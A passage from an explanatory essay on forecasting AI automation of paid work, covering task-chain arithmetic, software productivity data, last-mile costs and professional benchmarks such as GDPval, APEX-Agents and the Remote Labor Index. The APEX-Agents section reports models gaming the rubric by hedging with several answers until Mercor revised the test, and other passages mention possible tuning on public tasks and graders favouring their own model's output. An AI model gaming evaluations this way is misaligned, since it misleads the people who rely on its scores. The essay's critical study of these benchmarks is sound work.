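The average and the product also respond differently to improvements. Raising task 1 from 90% to 100% adds 4 points to the average but only moves the product from 9% to 10%. Raising task 5 from 30% to 90% adds 6 points to the average and triples the product to 27%. A forecaster who follows the average could therefore see slow progress while the agent starts finishing projects three times as often. If progress is concentrated on tasks that agents already do well, the average could instead rise quickly while the share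 of finished projects barely changes.

Few real projects use every task in an occupation. The same agent would give a client who needs only tasks 1 and 2 an acceptable result 72% of the time. Forecasting an automation rate from task scores requires knowing which tasks each project combines, and O*NET doesn't record that.

### Chains of steps

The same arithmetic applies within a task, since an agent may open files, run searches, calculate and edit many times before it finishes. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and every step has to be right, the chance of getting through 20 steps is

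0.95²⁰ = 0.36

If an agent completes each step correctly 99% of the time, its chance of finishing a 20-step job is 82%, assuming that errors are independent and every step must succeed. Small gains in reliability per step produce large gains in finished work, and longer jobs need more reliable steps to have the same chance of success. This is one reason to expect agents to do worse as tasks get longer.

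The calculation assumes that an error at any step is final. In practice an agent can run its code, see that it crashes and repair it. Suppose the agent notices a fraction c of its errors and gets one more try at those steps, with the same chance p of success. The chance of ending up with a correct step becomes

p + (1 − p) × c × p

Suppose an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, notices half of its errors and retries those steps once. Each step then ends up right 97.4% of the time, and a 20-step chain succeeds 59% of the time instead of 36%. If the agent notices 80% of its errors, the chain succeeds 79% of the time. Success depends heavily on whether errors are visible. A program crash is easy to notice, but a wrong assumption in a market forecast may look fine until a client reads it. Forecasts for long projects therefore need to account for how often the agent catches its mistakes,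 which matters as much as its success rate per step.

A person can also do the checking. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a worker who hands AI several consecutive steps, looks only at the final output and asks for another attempt if it is wrong. If checking takes time t and the steps succeed with probabilities q₁ to qₖ, the worker's expected time is

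t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₖ)

The formula converts unreliability into extra time. In one of the paper's examples, a person would need 25 units of time for the first of three steps, 6 for the second and 8 for the third. AI succeeds at these steps 95%, 30% and 90% of the time, and checking the third takes 4 units. If the firm gives each step to whichever does it in less time alone, the person does the first two, AI does the third, and the expected total is 35.4 units. If AI does all three in a row and only the final result is checked, an attempt succeeds 26% of the time, but the expected total, including retries, is 15.6 units. The firm therefore saves time by giving AI all three steps, including the second, at which it usually fails.

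This result assumes that the worker recognizes every bad output, that checking the end of the chain takes no longer when AI did the earlier steps, and that each new attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. The last assumption is wrong when an agent lacks a skill, because it will fail in the same way on every attempt. Still, the example shows why a firm might sensibly use an agent for work that the agent would fail three times out of four when tested without human help.

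The order of the steps also matters. In another of the economists' examples, AI does each of two steps with a 70% success rate, and checking either step takes 6 units, compared with 8 to do it by hand. Allowing for failed attempts, using AI for one step alone takes 6/0.7, or 8.6 units, so the firm keeps both steps manual if they are apart. If they are next to each other, they can share one check, and the pair takes 12.2 units, compared with 16 by hand. Putting a step that AI does badly between them removes that saving. Two jobs with identical lists of exposed tasks can therefore use AI to different extents.

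The economists looked for this pattern in documented business processes and in O*NET occupations, using a language model to put each occupation's tasks in order. People used AI on consecutive steps more often than would be expected by chance. When the exposed steps were scattered through a workflow, AI did a smaller share of the steps, even when the total share of exposed steps was the same. This is a correlation, and it concerns AI used alongside people, but it suggests that a job's average exposure leaves out something that affects adoption.

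### What happened in software

Software development offers the best evidence so far on whether gains in one task reach the finished product. Its stages leave public records. Developers write lines of code, save them in batches called commits, submit the changes to colleagues for review in "pull requests", and eventually publish a numbered release. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers one year earlier. The tools spanned three generations: autocomplete, agents that a developer supervises in real time, and agents that work independently and hand back a finished change.

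The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three, measured 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Stage | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A 180% rise in commits came with a 30% rise in releases. The economists also found that new apps became more common from mid-2025 in most of the four app marketplaces they checked, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase in any of them.

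They explain the drop with a model that sits between adding and a strict weakest link. When output at one stage rises by a factor A, output at the next stage rises by

G = [θAʳ + (1 − θ)]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the weight of the earlier stage's output in the later stage, and σ measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. The economists estimate σ at 0.25, a low value that makes r equal to −3. If θ is one half, a value chosen here for illustration, doubling the code raises the next stage's output by 21%. A tenfold or even unlimited increase raises it by only 26%, because people still have to review and combine the extra code before it is of much use. In the O-ring formula, by contrast, doubling the quality of one task doubles the output of the whole job.

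The 30% figure for releases covers only two of the three generations of tools, because independent agents couldn't publish releases themselves. It is also imprecise, since it counts only developers who had published releases before adopting a tool. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work because agents tend to write longer code than people. Developers also chose when to adopt the tools, so enthusiasm may account for some of the gains. Adopting Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software, came with a 23% rise in commits, though that is far less than the 109% rise for supervised agents alone.

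Among early users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the tool's effect on commits was flat through mid-2025 and rose sharply after a stronger model came out that November. Better models could ease the bottleneck in reviewing and releasing software if they take over those steps too. But the data are evidence against forecasting the gain in finished software by multiplying the gain in coding by coding's share of the job.

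### Paying for the last mile

A firm may leave a task to people even when an agent could complete it, because fitting the agent to that firm costs too much. In *The last mile problem in AI* (Brookings, 2024), Fleming, Li and Thompson estimated the effect of these last-mile costs for computer vision, AI that interprets images. They found 414 tasks in O*NET that such systems could take over, asked people who do those tasks how accurate a system would have to be, and compared the cost of building it with the wages it would save.

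The economists give the example of a bakery with five bakers who each cost $48,000 a year and spend 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. Automating the checks would save 5 × $48,000 × 0.06, or about $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost. A large industrial bakery could spread the same cost over many more bakers. If the system cost $200,000 a year (an invented figure), it would pay off for a bakery with about 70 or more bakers. The economists call this threshold the minimum viable scale.

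They judged 80% of vision tasks technically feasible to automate, but found automation cheaper than labor for only 23%, measured by the wages paid for them. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. If suppliers sold one system to a whole industry at competitive prices, the share could reach 88%. Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Scale*, have since included such fixed costs in a general model of automation, in which AI's advantage over labor depends on how much of a task there is to do.

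How much a firm saves by automating a task depends on how many of the job's other tasks still need a person. Imas describes a firm that could spend $10 million to automate one task. The firm saves only some of a worker's time if 19 other tasks still need a person, but it saves the entire wage if this is the last task left. Firms may therefore invest late and all at once, which would make adoption hard to extrapolate from earlier years.

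The 23% figure is a poor guide to today's language models because each vision system needed its own training images, whereas a firm can often give a general-purpose agent written instructions and a folder of files. That lowers the setup cost, but someone still has to connect the agent to company records and check its early work. A client with a one-off freelance project can't spread that cost over later projects, so an agent is worth using there only if it can succeed with little more than the brief and files the client would have sent to a freelancer.

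## Tests on tasks written by professionals

Several groups now test agents on the kind of assignment freelancers often get, with only a written brief and a folder of files to start from. The best-known test is GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025 and named after gross domestic product. Professionals based its tasks on their own work, and others in the same occupation compare the agent's deliverable with a human one. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) explain how OpenAI built the test.

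### From occupation lists to assignments

GDPval covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each account for more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, its developers looked for the five occupations with the highest total wages among those that consist mainly of computer work. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labeled each O*NET task as digital or not. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the total, with each task weighted by the average of its relevance, importance and frequency ratings. The 44 occupations include lawyers, order clerks, registered nurses and private detectives, and their workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. The weights leave out how long each task takes, so an occupation such as nursing can count as mainly digital even if its workers spend most of their hours on other tasks.

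OpenAI then recruited people with at least four years' experience in these occupations, and 14 years on average. Fewer than one in ten applicants contributed tasks. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and a deliverable the professional produced. Reviewers from the same occupation checked that a colleague could do the task with the material supplied, and each task went through about five human reviews. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. OpenAI published the requests and files for 220 of them, five per occupation, and the main results come from this public set.

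The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. Half of the tasks in the full set take four hours or less, and the longest takes 605 hours.

The task writers also matched their requests to O*NET's task statements. The 220 public tasks cover 26 of the database's 41 general work activities, but only 208 of the 1,470 task statements, or 14%. Most tasks combine several statements into one deliverable, so forecasters don't have to guess how scores on separate statements add up. But coverage is thin. A published result for lawyers, for example, depends on five tasks.

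### One task from prompt to grade

The research firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the test, and its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reproduces one public task in full. The agent acts as the audio technician for a touring band and has to draw a stage plot, the one-page diagram that shows each venue where to put the equipment.

The prompt describes five musicians. Two singers use in-ear monitors, so each of their microphones needs a split cable that feeds both the earpiece and the main sound desk. Both singers also want floor speakers in front of them. The drummer sings too, has no earpiece, and needs a floor speaker at about the 10 o'clock position. The guitarist doesn't sing. The bass player has a microphone for talking to the audience, and also plays an accordion and an acoustic guitar, each of which needs its own connection box. The deliverable is a landscape PDF with the front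 of the stage at the bottom, an icon for every item, and numbered lists of inputs and outputs that match the drawing.

By this description, the plot needs at least four microphones, two connection boxes, five floor speakers and two earpiece feeds. An agent could get all of these right and still overlap the labels, or draw an attractive page with the drummer's speaker on the wrong side.

For OpenAI's 2025 results, each model attempted the task three times. An audio professional received the request and two unlabeled deliverables, one from the model and one from a person, and ranked the deliverables. Three graders judged each attempt, so each model got nine verdicts per task. If three verdicts were "better", two "as good as" and four "worse", the model's win-or-tie rate on the task would be 5/9, or 56%. The published score is the average of this rate over all 220 tasks. Each comparison took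 a grader more than an hour on average.

The graders didn't know which deliverable came from a model, but they could sometimes guess. Patwardhan and colleagues report that OpenAI's models tended to use em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

### From half to 85%

When the benchmark was released, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, with a win-or-tie rate of 47.6%. OpenAI's own models had improved quickly, from a win rate of 12.5% for GPT-4o, released in spring 2024, to 39% for GPT-5, released in summer 2025. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached a win-or-tie rate of 74% by February 2026, with 60% wins and 14% ties. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* added results for six models, four of which are in the table.

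| Reported | Model | Win-or-tie rate |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 74% |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |

OpenAI then stopped giving the rate in its main results. *GPT‑5.6* (2026), from July, gives Artificial Analysis's ratings instead. *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, leaves out GDPval and reports newer tests where models have more room to improve. The model scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which covers long professional workflows in 55 fields, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which uses simulated business software.

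Artificial Analysis still ranks new models on the public GDPval tasks. Its judges compare deliverables from two models at a time, and it converts the results into Elo ratings, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fixed at 1600. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder at 1857 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856, with margins of error of about 26 points. Under the usual Elo formula, Opus 5.5's 266-point lead over DeepSeek V4.1 Flash means it would win about 82% of comparisons between the two. The comparisons include no human deliverables, so the ratings don't measure how often a model matches a professional.

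The 2025 averages also combined very different results for different kinds of work. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 48% of comparisons when the deliverable was a PowerPoint file but only 14% when it was plain text. According to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, graders of software development tasks usually preferred the two leading models' work to that of human professionals. The models did worse in many occupations that depend on long-term relationships or on working out what a client really wants.

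Work that loses a comparison on GDPval can still be useful. OpenAI had other experts review a sample of comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, and they most often called its deliverable acceptable but weaker than the human one. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in 23% they thought GPT-5's version was better. GPT-5 failed to win in 61% of comparisons, so if the sample was typical, its work was unfit for use in about 18% of them (0.61 × 0.29). The win-or-tie rate is therefore a stricter standard than usefulness. It is close to the standard for an automation rate, which also requires work at least as good as the paid professional's.

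### Expert and automated graders

To save time and money, OpenAI also trained a version of GPT-5 to predict the experts' verdicts. The automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. A five-point gap sounds small, but its size depends on how Patwardhan and colleagues measure agreement. They score a verdict as 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the grader prefers the human's. For two verdicts H and A,

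agreement = 1 − |H − A|

A grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50% on this measure, because a tie is only half a point away from a win or a loss. The experts score at most 21 points above that baseline and the automated grader at most 16, so the grader's margin over the baseline is at most about three-quarters of the experts' margin.

Agreement also depends on the model being judged and is highest for weak models, whose work is easy to tell from a professional's. If a model loses seven comparisons out of eight, a grader that always picks the professional's work will be right that often. The automated grader agreed least with experts on the work of strong OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that models tend to favor their own output.

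Random grading errors can distort a trend even when they don't favor any model. Suppose experts would prefer a model's work in 80% of comparisons, and an automated grader randomly reverses their verdict in 20% of cases. The measured rate is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. A true rate of 50% would still be measured as 50%, so a rise from 50% to 80% would look like a slower rise, from 50% to 68%. If the grader also favors one company's style, more comparisons won't remove that bias.

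The automated grader can't grade 12 of the 220 public tasks, for instance because they require internet access or involve sounds other than speech. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) calls it an experimental service that is "not yet as reliable as expert graders" and says OpenAI doesn't use it to replace them.

Other organizations rely on AI judges anyway. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to write tests and training data for AI, scores models on 213 of the public tasks with a judge from Google, Gemini 3 Flash, according to Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology*. It has also added 132 new tasks. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* gives these average scores, which are not win-or-tie rates:

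| Model | Public tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.3% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 85.9% | 76.4% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 87.0% | 70.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% | 68.7% |

All four models do worse on the new tasks. The new tasks may be harder, or developers may have tuned their models, deliberately or not, on the older tasks, which have been public since 2025. Greater difficulty alone would probably lower the scores of similar models by similar amounts, but the drops range from 9.5 points for Gemini 4 Argon to 17.9 for Claude Fable 5.1. Mercor found a larger drop for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, from 85.6% to 62.9%. Some models therefore seem to have gained more than others from the older tasks being public. A forecast of performance on new client work should start from the lower scores.

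### Searching a cluttered office

Mercor's own test, APEX-Agents, covers fewer jobs than GDPval but better reflects the disorder of office work. It has 480 tasks, 160 each for investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. According to Epoch AI's *APEX-Agents*, professionals first spent five to ten days building each of 33 "worlds", simulated projects that average more than 160 files. They then wrote tasks that require information from those files, which agents must complete without web access. In one task, the agent must decide whether the data exposed in a breach is personal data under European privacy law. The folder holds documents about the breach, but also files for an unrelated client and privacy laws from outside Europe.

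These tasks are shorter than GDPval's, at about two hours of a professional's time, and roughly 90% of them end in a written answer instead of a file. An AI judge marks each answer against a rubric, a list of statements that must be true of a correct answer. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* defines two scores:

- The mean score is the average percentage of rubric items that the agent's answers meet.
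- Pass@1 is the percentage of tasks on which the agent meets every item in a single attempt.

Mean scores and pass rates differ in the same way as adding and multiplying task results. In the current version, a rubric has about four items. If an agent met each item 84% of the time and the items were independent, its mean score would be 84%, but it would pass only 50% of tasks (0.84⁴), because passing requires meeting all four items.

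*APEX-Agents* (2026) reported the first Pass@1 scores in January, and they were low. Google's Gemini 3 Flash led with 24.0%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 23.0%, and the two models with freely available weights scored under 5%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 30% in February.

In July, Mercor discovered that some models were raising their scores by hedging. A model could give several answers and get credit if one was correct, because the rubric only checked whether the right answer was present. A banker who valued a company with both the median and the mean, and left the client to choose, would not have finished the job. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) describes the fixes. Experts cut the set to 240 tasks and made sure each had one correct answer. They put some of the clarifying details in emails and other project files, where an employee would look for them. A new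 AI judge gives no credit for hedged items.

On the revised test, Claude Fable 5.1 led in September with a Pass@1 of 68.6%. The rise from 30% in February overstates progress because the clearer tasks raised scores generally. Mercor's latest list has Gemini 4 Carbon first at 84.2% and Claude Fable 5.2 third at 80.1%, but the list doesn't show whether these are mean scores or Pass@1.

Bennett and colleagues also ran each model four times on every task. GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent, passing 56.3% of tasks all four times. If it had been equally likely to pass every task, even a 68.6% pass rate would have produced four passes on only 22% of tasks (0.686⁴). Its successes must therefore be concentrated on certain tasks, which it passes nearly every time, while it repeatedly fails others. This pattern is useful to a firm that can learn which tasks the model passes reliably.

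Two tests of similar work can give very different results. On Harvey LAB, a set of 1,749 legal tasks that attorneys wrote, Gemini 4 Argon has the best score on Mercor's list, 27.4%. The same model scores 82.4% on APEX-Agents, a third of which is legal work. Harvey LAB counts only tasks on which the agent meets every rubric item, and its deliverables are finished documents such as memos and marked-up contracts, so it probably comes closer to what a law firm would accept. A forecast of how soon agents will do a junior lawyer's work would be very different depending on which score it used.

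### Scenarios generated from O*NET

Somerstep and colleagues built the Open Source Economic Index without professionals, using a language model to write workplace scenarios from O*NET tasks. Software picks suitable tools for each task, and every scenario has an answer key of correct tool calls. The researchers argue that testing O*NET tasks directly removes the ambiguity of custom-written ones, but the model still had to choose the details of each request, as a professional does for GDPval.

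Unlike GDPval, the index includes about 3,200 scenarios in which the researchers removed key details from the request, so the agent had to ask a simulated user for them. The agent typically asked for only some of the missing details but often still finished the workflow. Working with the simulated user made it better at following the overall workflow but worse at choosing the right tools, and it made more claims that the tools' output didn't support. The tools correspond to at most a third of the software types that O*NET lists, and the scenarios don't involve editing documents or slides. The index is therefore better suited to finding errors in tool use than to forecasting when agents will complete whole projects.

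### What a high score would mean

Brand and Burnham, of the research institute Epoch AI, reviewed GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index in February 2026. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects. In June, Dunham (2026), in *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*, described it as a new benchmark from the data company Scale AI and reported a top score of 4.17%.

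Brand and Burnham's main criticism is that the tasks are too self-contained. An agent gets one prompt and hands in one set of files, and nobody answers questions, comments on a draft or changes the requirements. GDPval's prompts and files supply the information the agent needs, apart from what it can find on the web, whereas an office worker has to search many systems and keep the firm's policies in mind. For example, the prompt for the band's stage plot includes the drummer's request for a speaker at 10 o'clock. In real life, finding out such details would be much of the technician's work.

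OpenAI acknowledges most of this. Patwardhan and colleagues list physical work, tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software and communication between people as outside the test's scope. They also tested GPT-5 on prompts cut to 42% of their original length, which left out details such as where to find data in the files and how to format the result. It did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Newer models may cope better than this 2025 one, but the result suggests that scores on complete briefs overstate performance on vague ones.

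The scores could also be too low. Brand and Burnham suspect that the original scaffold for APEX-Agents held models back because it had 79 tools, many of them wrappers around standard software that the models already knew how to use. In OpenAI's own experiment, telling GPT-5 to check the layout of every file and making small changes to the scaffold raised its win rate by about five points. On the other hand, GDPval gets easier with time. About 5% of its public tasks are set at a date that has since passed, such as one on the outlook for energy markets in the first half of 2025, and an agent with web access can now look up what happened.

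Brand and Burnham conclude that high scores would mean people delegate more tasks to AI, not that AI replaces whole jobs. They expect work to change as programming has, with more time spent planning, delegating and checking results. They infer this from the design of the tests, none of which measures what happens to a job. Their conclusion is also more about jobs than projects. A freelance project with a complete brief is itself a delegated task, so near-perfect scores on GDPval would be evidence that agents can deliver some paid projects, even if employees' jobs remained.

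OpenAI's cost figures support the point about checking. A professional takes 404 minutes on average for a public GDPval task, and judging a model's deliverable takes 109 minutes. GPT-5 produces one about 90 times faster than a person, in under five minutes. Patwardhan and colleagues consider a professional who tries the model once, checks the result and redoes the task if it isn't good enough. With w as the model's win rate, the expected time is

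model time + checking time + (1 − w) × professional's time

For GPT-5, with a win rate of 39%, the total comes to about 360 minutes, only 1.12 times faster than working without it. With GPT-4o, the professional would have lost time. If the win rate were 85% and the other figures stayed the same, the total would be 174 minutes, or 2.3 times faster, and checking would take up almost two-thirds of it. The formula omits the consequences of a serious mistake that the professional misses. It also assumes that the professional redoes a rejected task from scratch, although many rejected deliverables need only repairs.

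## Tests on real freelance projects

Professionals wrote GDPval's assignments for the test, whereas freelance marketplaces hold projects that clients ordered and paid for, each with a brief, a price and a finished product. Scale AI, which helped build the best-known test based on freelance projects, chose them because it thinks they show most clearly what agents can do on their own.

### Software jobs scored in dollars

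In February 2025, OpenAI researchers released SWE-Lancer, a test built from more than 1,400 software jobs from Upwork, a marketplace where clients hire freelancers. The jobs had paid $1 million in total, from $50 for a small bug fix to $32,000 for a new feature. In some, the model had to change the code, and automated tests checked the result by operating the app as a user would. In others, it had to choose between freelancers' proposals, and a choice counted as correct if it matched the original manager's. A model was credited with the price of each job it got right.

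The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned about $400,000. That total overstates its skill, because a model choosing from a handful of proposals will sometimes guess right and collect the full price. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved only 26% of the coding jobs in the public part of the test. A year later, OpenAI reported 81% for GPT-5.3-Codex on a revised version of those jobs. Progress was fast, but the jobs all concern one company's expense-tracking app, and programs can check the results.

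### How the Remote Labor Index came together

The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI released it in October 2025. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 240 projects from 23 fields, including video, architecture, product design, audio, games and data analysis. Professionals spent more than 6,000 hours on these projects, which were worth about $144,000. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few very large ones raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

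The researchers decided against sorting the projects by O*NET's categories. They found its activity descriptions too generic (one is "Retrieve information from electronic sources") and its occupations better suited to long-term jobs than to single projects. They used Upwork's list of 64 categories instead. As a result, a score on the index can't easily be translated into a list of O*NET tasks that agents have mastered.

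The researchers first dropped categories that didn't suit a standard test, then advertised on Upwork in each of the remaining 43. The 358 freelancers they hired supplied 550 pieces of past work, for an average of $41 each. The researchers then removed unsuitable projects, replaced company names and asked for missing files, until each brief and its files contained everything needed to do the work. They also added some projects from outside Upwork, including a few they commissioned. As a result, most but not all of the 240 projects had a paying client, and some of the prices are the professional's estimate of a fair fee.

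Evaluators also had to be able to open and judge each deliverable in a web-based viewer, mostly by looking or listening. This favors logos, floor plans, animations and sound effects over backend software. The freelancers chose which samples to sell and probably picked good ones, in which case the human standard is higher than in an ordinary freelance job.

### One project from brief to verdict

In one of the published projects, a client wants to redesign an apartment. The client asks for three bathroom designs, each with at least three rendered views, a materials board and the 3D model used to make the renders. For the rest of the apartment, the client wants six furniture layouts, one of which also needs plans for lighting, electrics, floor finishes and the toilet installation. The client also wants a clean tracing of the original floor plan.

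The agent gets a scanned floor plan, site photos and some extra measurements. The scan is in meters, but the client wants furniture sizes and clearances in feet and inches. A freelancer could ask the client about anything unclear, but the agent's instructions include "Do not ask any questions".

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from July 2026, shows what three models delivered. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of the bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no textures. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, with a more accurate floor plan and a more detailed 3D model, but the Center concluded that a client would not accept its work as finished.

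To reach a verdict, an evaluator reads the brief, studies the professional's deliverable, opens the agent's files and chooses one of three ratings:

1. The agent's work doesn't satisfy the brief as well as the professional's, or is much worse, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the standard for 2 and is better overall than the professional's work.

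Three evaluators judge each deliverable, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects rated 2 or 3. Evaluators can stop as soon as they find a fatal flaw, and they are supposed to overlook any minor omission that the professional also made. Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed checklists, as Mercor uses for APEX-Agents, but found that a design could meet every item and still look amateurish.

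### How far to trust the verdicts

Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. This is weak evidence that they can recognize good work, because almost all deliverables failed in 2025. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of deliverables would also agree 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²).

The researchers' other checks are more informative. They re-examined every deliverable that evaluators had accepted, so wrong acceptances are unlikely. Two of them also re-judged a random sample of 50 projects and found no wrong rejections. A sample of 50 can't rule out a small error rate, and the researchers put the upper limit at 5.8%. If evaluators had wrongly rejected deliverables at that rate, the top score in 2025 should have been about 8% instead of 2.5%.

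Evaluators on the index also know which deliverable came from the agent, whereas GDPval's graders see unlabeled files. The index's evaluators are trained on typical AI mistakes, such as garbled text in images. This helps them catch problems like those in GPT-5.5's bathroom picture, but it may also make them stricter with agents than a client would be.

### From 6 projects to 99

The table shows the main scores since the release. The project counts are calculated from the percentages, since every published score matches a whole number out of 240. The last column gives a 95% range, calculated for this comparison with the Wilson method, which works for small percentages. The range assumes that the 240 projects are a random sample of similar work.

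| Reported | Model | Automation rate | Projects | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 | 1.2–5.3% |
| By June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 | 2.3–7.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 | 3.8–10.1% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 | 5.5–12.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | 11.8–21.0% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 | 16.2–26.4% |
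| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 | 16.5–26.9% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 | 35.2–47.6% |

Luck could explain small differences in the table, such as the four-project gap between Manus and Opus 4.6 or the five-project gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. But the rise from 6 projects to 38 is far too large to be chance. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the official leaderboard, gives no confidence intervals, so it is easy to read too much into the order of the low scores. For example, Gemini 3 Pro ranks below several older models, but it completed three projects and they completed four to six.

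Fable 5 has two published scores, 16.1% and 15.8%. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reported 16.1% on July 6. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, evaluators had judged only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. Fable 5 had passed 35 of them, which is 16.1%, and would have scored 14.6% if it had failed the other 22. By late July, the leaderboard showed 15.8%, which corresponds to 38 of 240, so Fable 5 seems to have passed three of those 22.

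The scores also seem to include the ten projects that the researchers made public, because 2.5% and 8.33% correspond to whole numbers of projects out of 240 but not out of 230. Scale Labs, however, says it scores only the 230 private projects because developers could accidentally train models on the public ones. If a model passed all ten because it had seen them before, this would add at most 4.2 points to its score, which is a lot for a score of 6% but not for a score of 41%.

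The November figures come from the launch of Fable 5.2, when Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for the model at a high effort setting (*Claude Fable 5.2*). The industry analyst Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, attributes the other scores in that comparison to Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 therefore completed nearly twice as many projects as either of them. Comparing its score with the 15.8% from July is less reliable, because the time limits, budgets and judging may have changed.

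### Better models or a better setup

Between the first results and those of July 2026, the researchers changed almost everything around the models.

| | 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time per project | One hour by default | Up to 24 hours |
| Spending limit | $30 | $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Scaffold | General-purpose tools, or the product's own | Claude Code or Codex CLI, with added control of a desktop |
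| Software | Basic tools and generators for images, speech and video | Over 30 professional applications, and a powerful graphics chip if needed |
| Review | The agent checks its own work, if at all | A separate critic agent reviews the work |

The critic agent opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the work with the brief, as a demanding client would. The working agent then revises until the critic approves the work or the money runs out. The Center for AI Safety added this step because agents tend to overrate their own work. It reports that the step improves results but doesn't say by how much.

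The Center didn't publish a rerun of an older model in the new setup, which would have separated the effect of the setup from that of the model. The published scores still allow a rough split. Fable 5 completed 28 more projects than Opus 4.6 and 18 more than Opus 4.8. Most of the 18-project difference should come from the model, because Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both ran in Claude Code with the same time limit and the same kind of critic. Fable 5 had three times the budget, but it also costs more per word, so the extra money didn't buy three times as much work. Opus 4.8 completed the other 10 projects more than Opus 4.6, and any share of that gain could come from the new setup.

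In the 2025 results, GPT-5 completed four projects when it worked through typed commands and two when it operated a desktop with mouse and keyboard. The difference could be chance with such small numbers, but it fits the Center's view that a weak scaffold can hide what a model can do. The newer scores are therefore a better guide to what a client could get from an agent today, but a trend line through all the scores would reflect improvements in testing as well as in models.

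The new setup also costs more. In 2025, an agent's deliverable cost $2.34 on average, and no model reached the $30 limit. If Fable 5 had spent the full $150 limit on each of the 240 projects, its 38 successes would have cost $947 each, more than the average project's price of $633. The actual cost must be lower, because the Center set the limit so that most projects would finish below it.

Mazeika and colleagues have a measure of savings, which they call autoflation. It is the percentage by which AI reduces the cost of buying all the projects:

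autoflation = 1 − (sum of the cheapest acceptable option for each project) / (sum of the professionals' prices)

Suppose two projects are priced at $200 and $600, and an agent completes only the $200 one, for $5. The total cost falls from $800 to $605, so autoflation is 24%. The formula leaves out the cost of the failed attempt and of checking both deliverables, so real savings would be smaller.

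Agents in 2025 also tended to succeed on cheaper projects. The six that Manus completed were together worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the total value, half its automation rate. A forecast of how much freelance income agents could replace should therefore use both the number of projects and their value.

### An automated judge that was too generous

Like OpenAI with GDPval, the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, an agent that opens both deliverables in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The Center set the judge's threshold so that its pass rate on four earlier models, including GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, matched the 3.3% from human evaluators. It then tried the judge on two newer models.

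| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The automated judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect. But its scores for the new models were two to three times too high.

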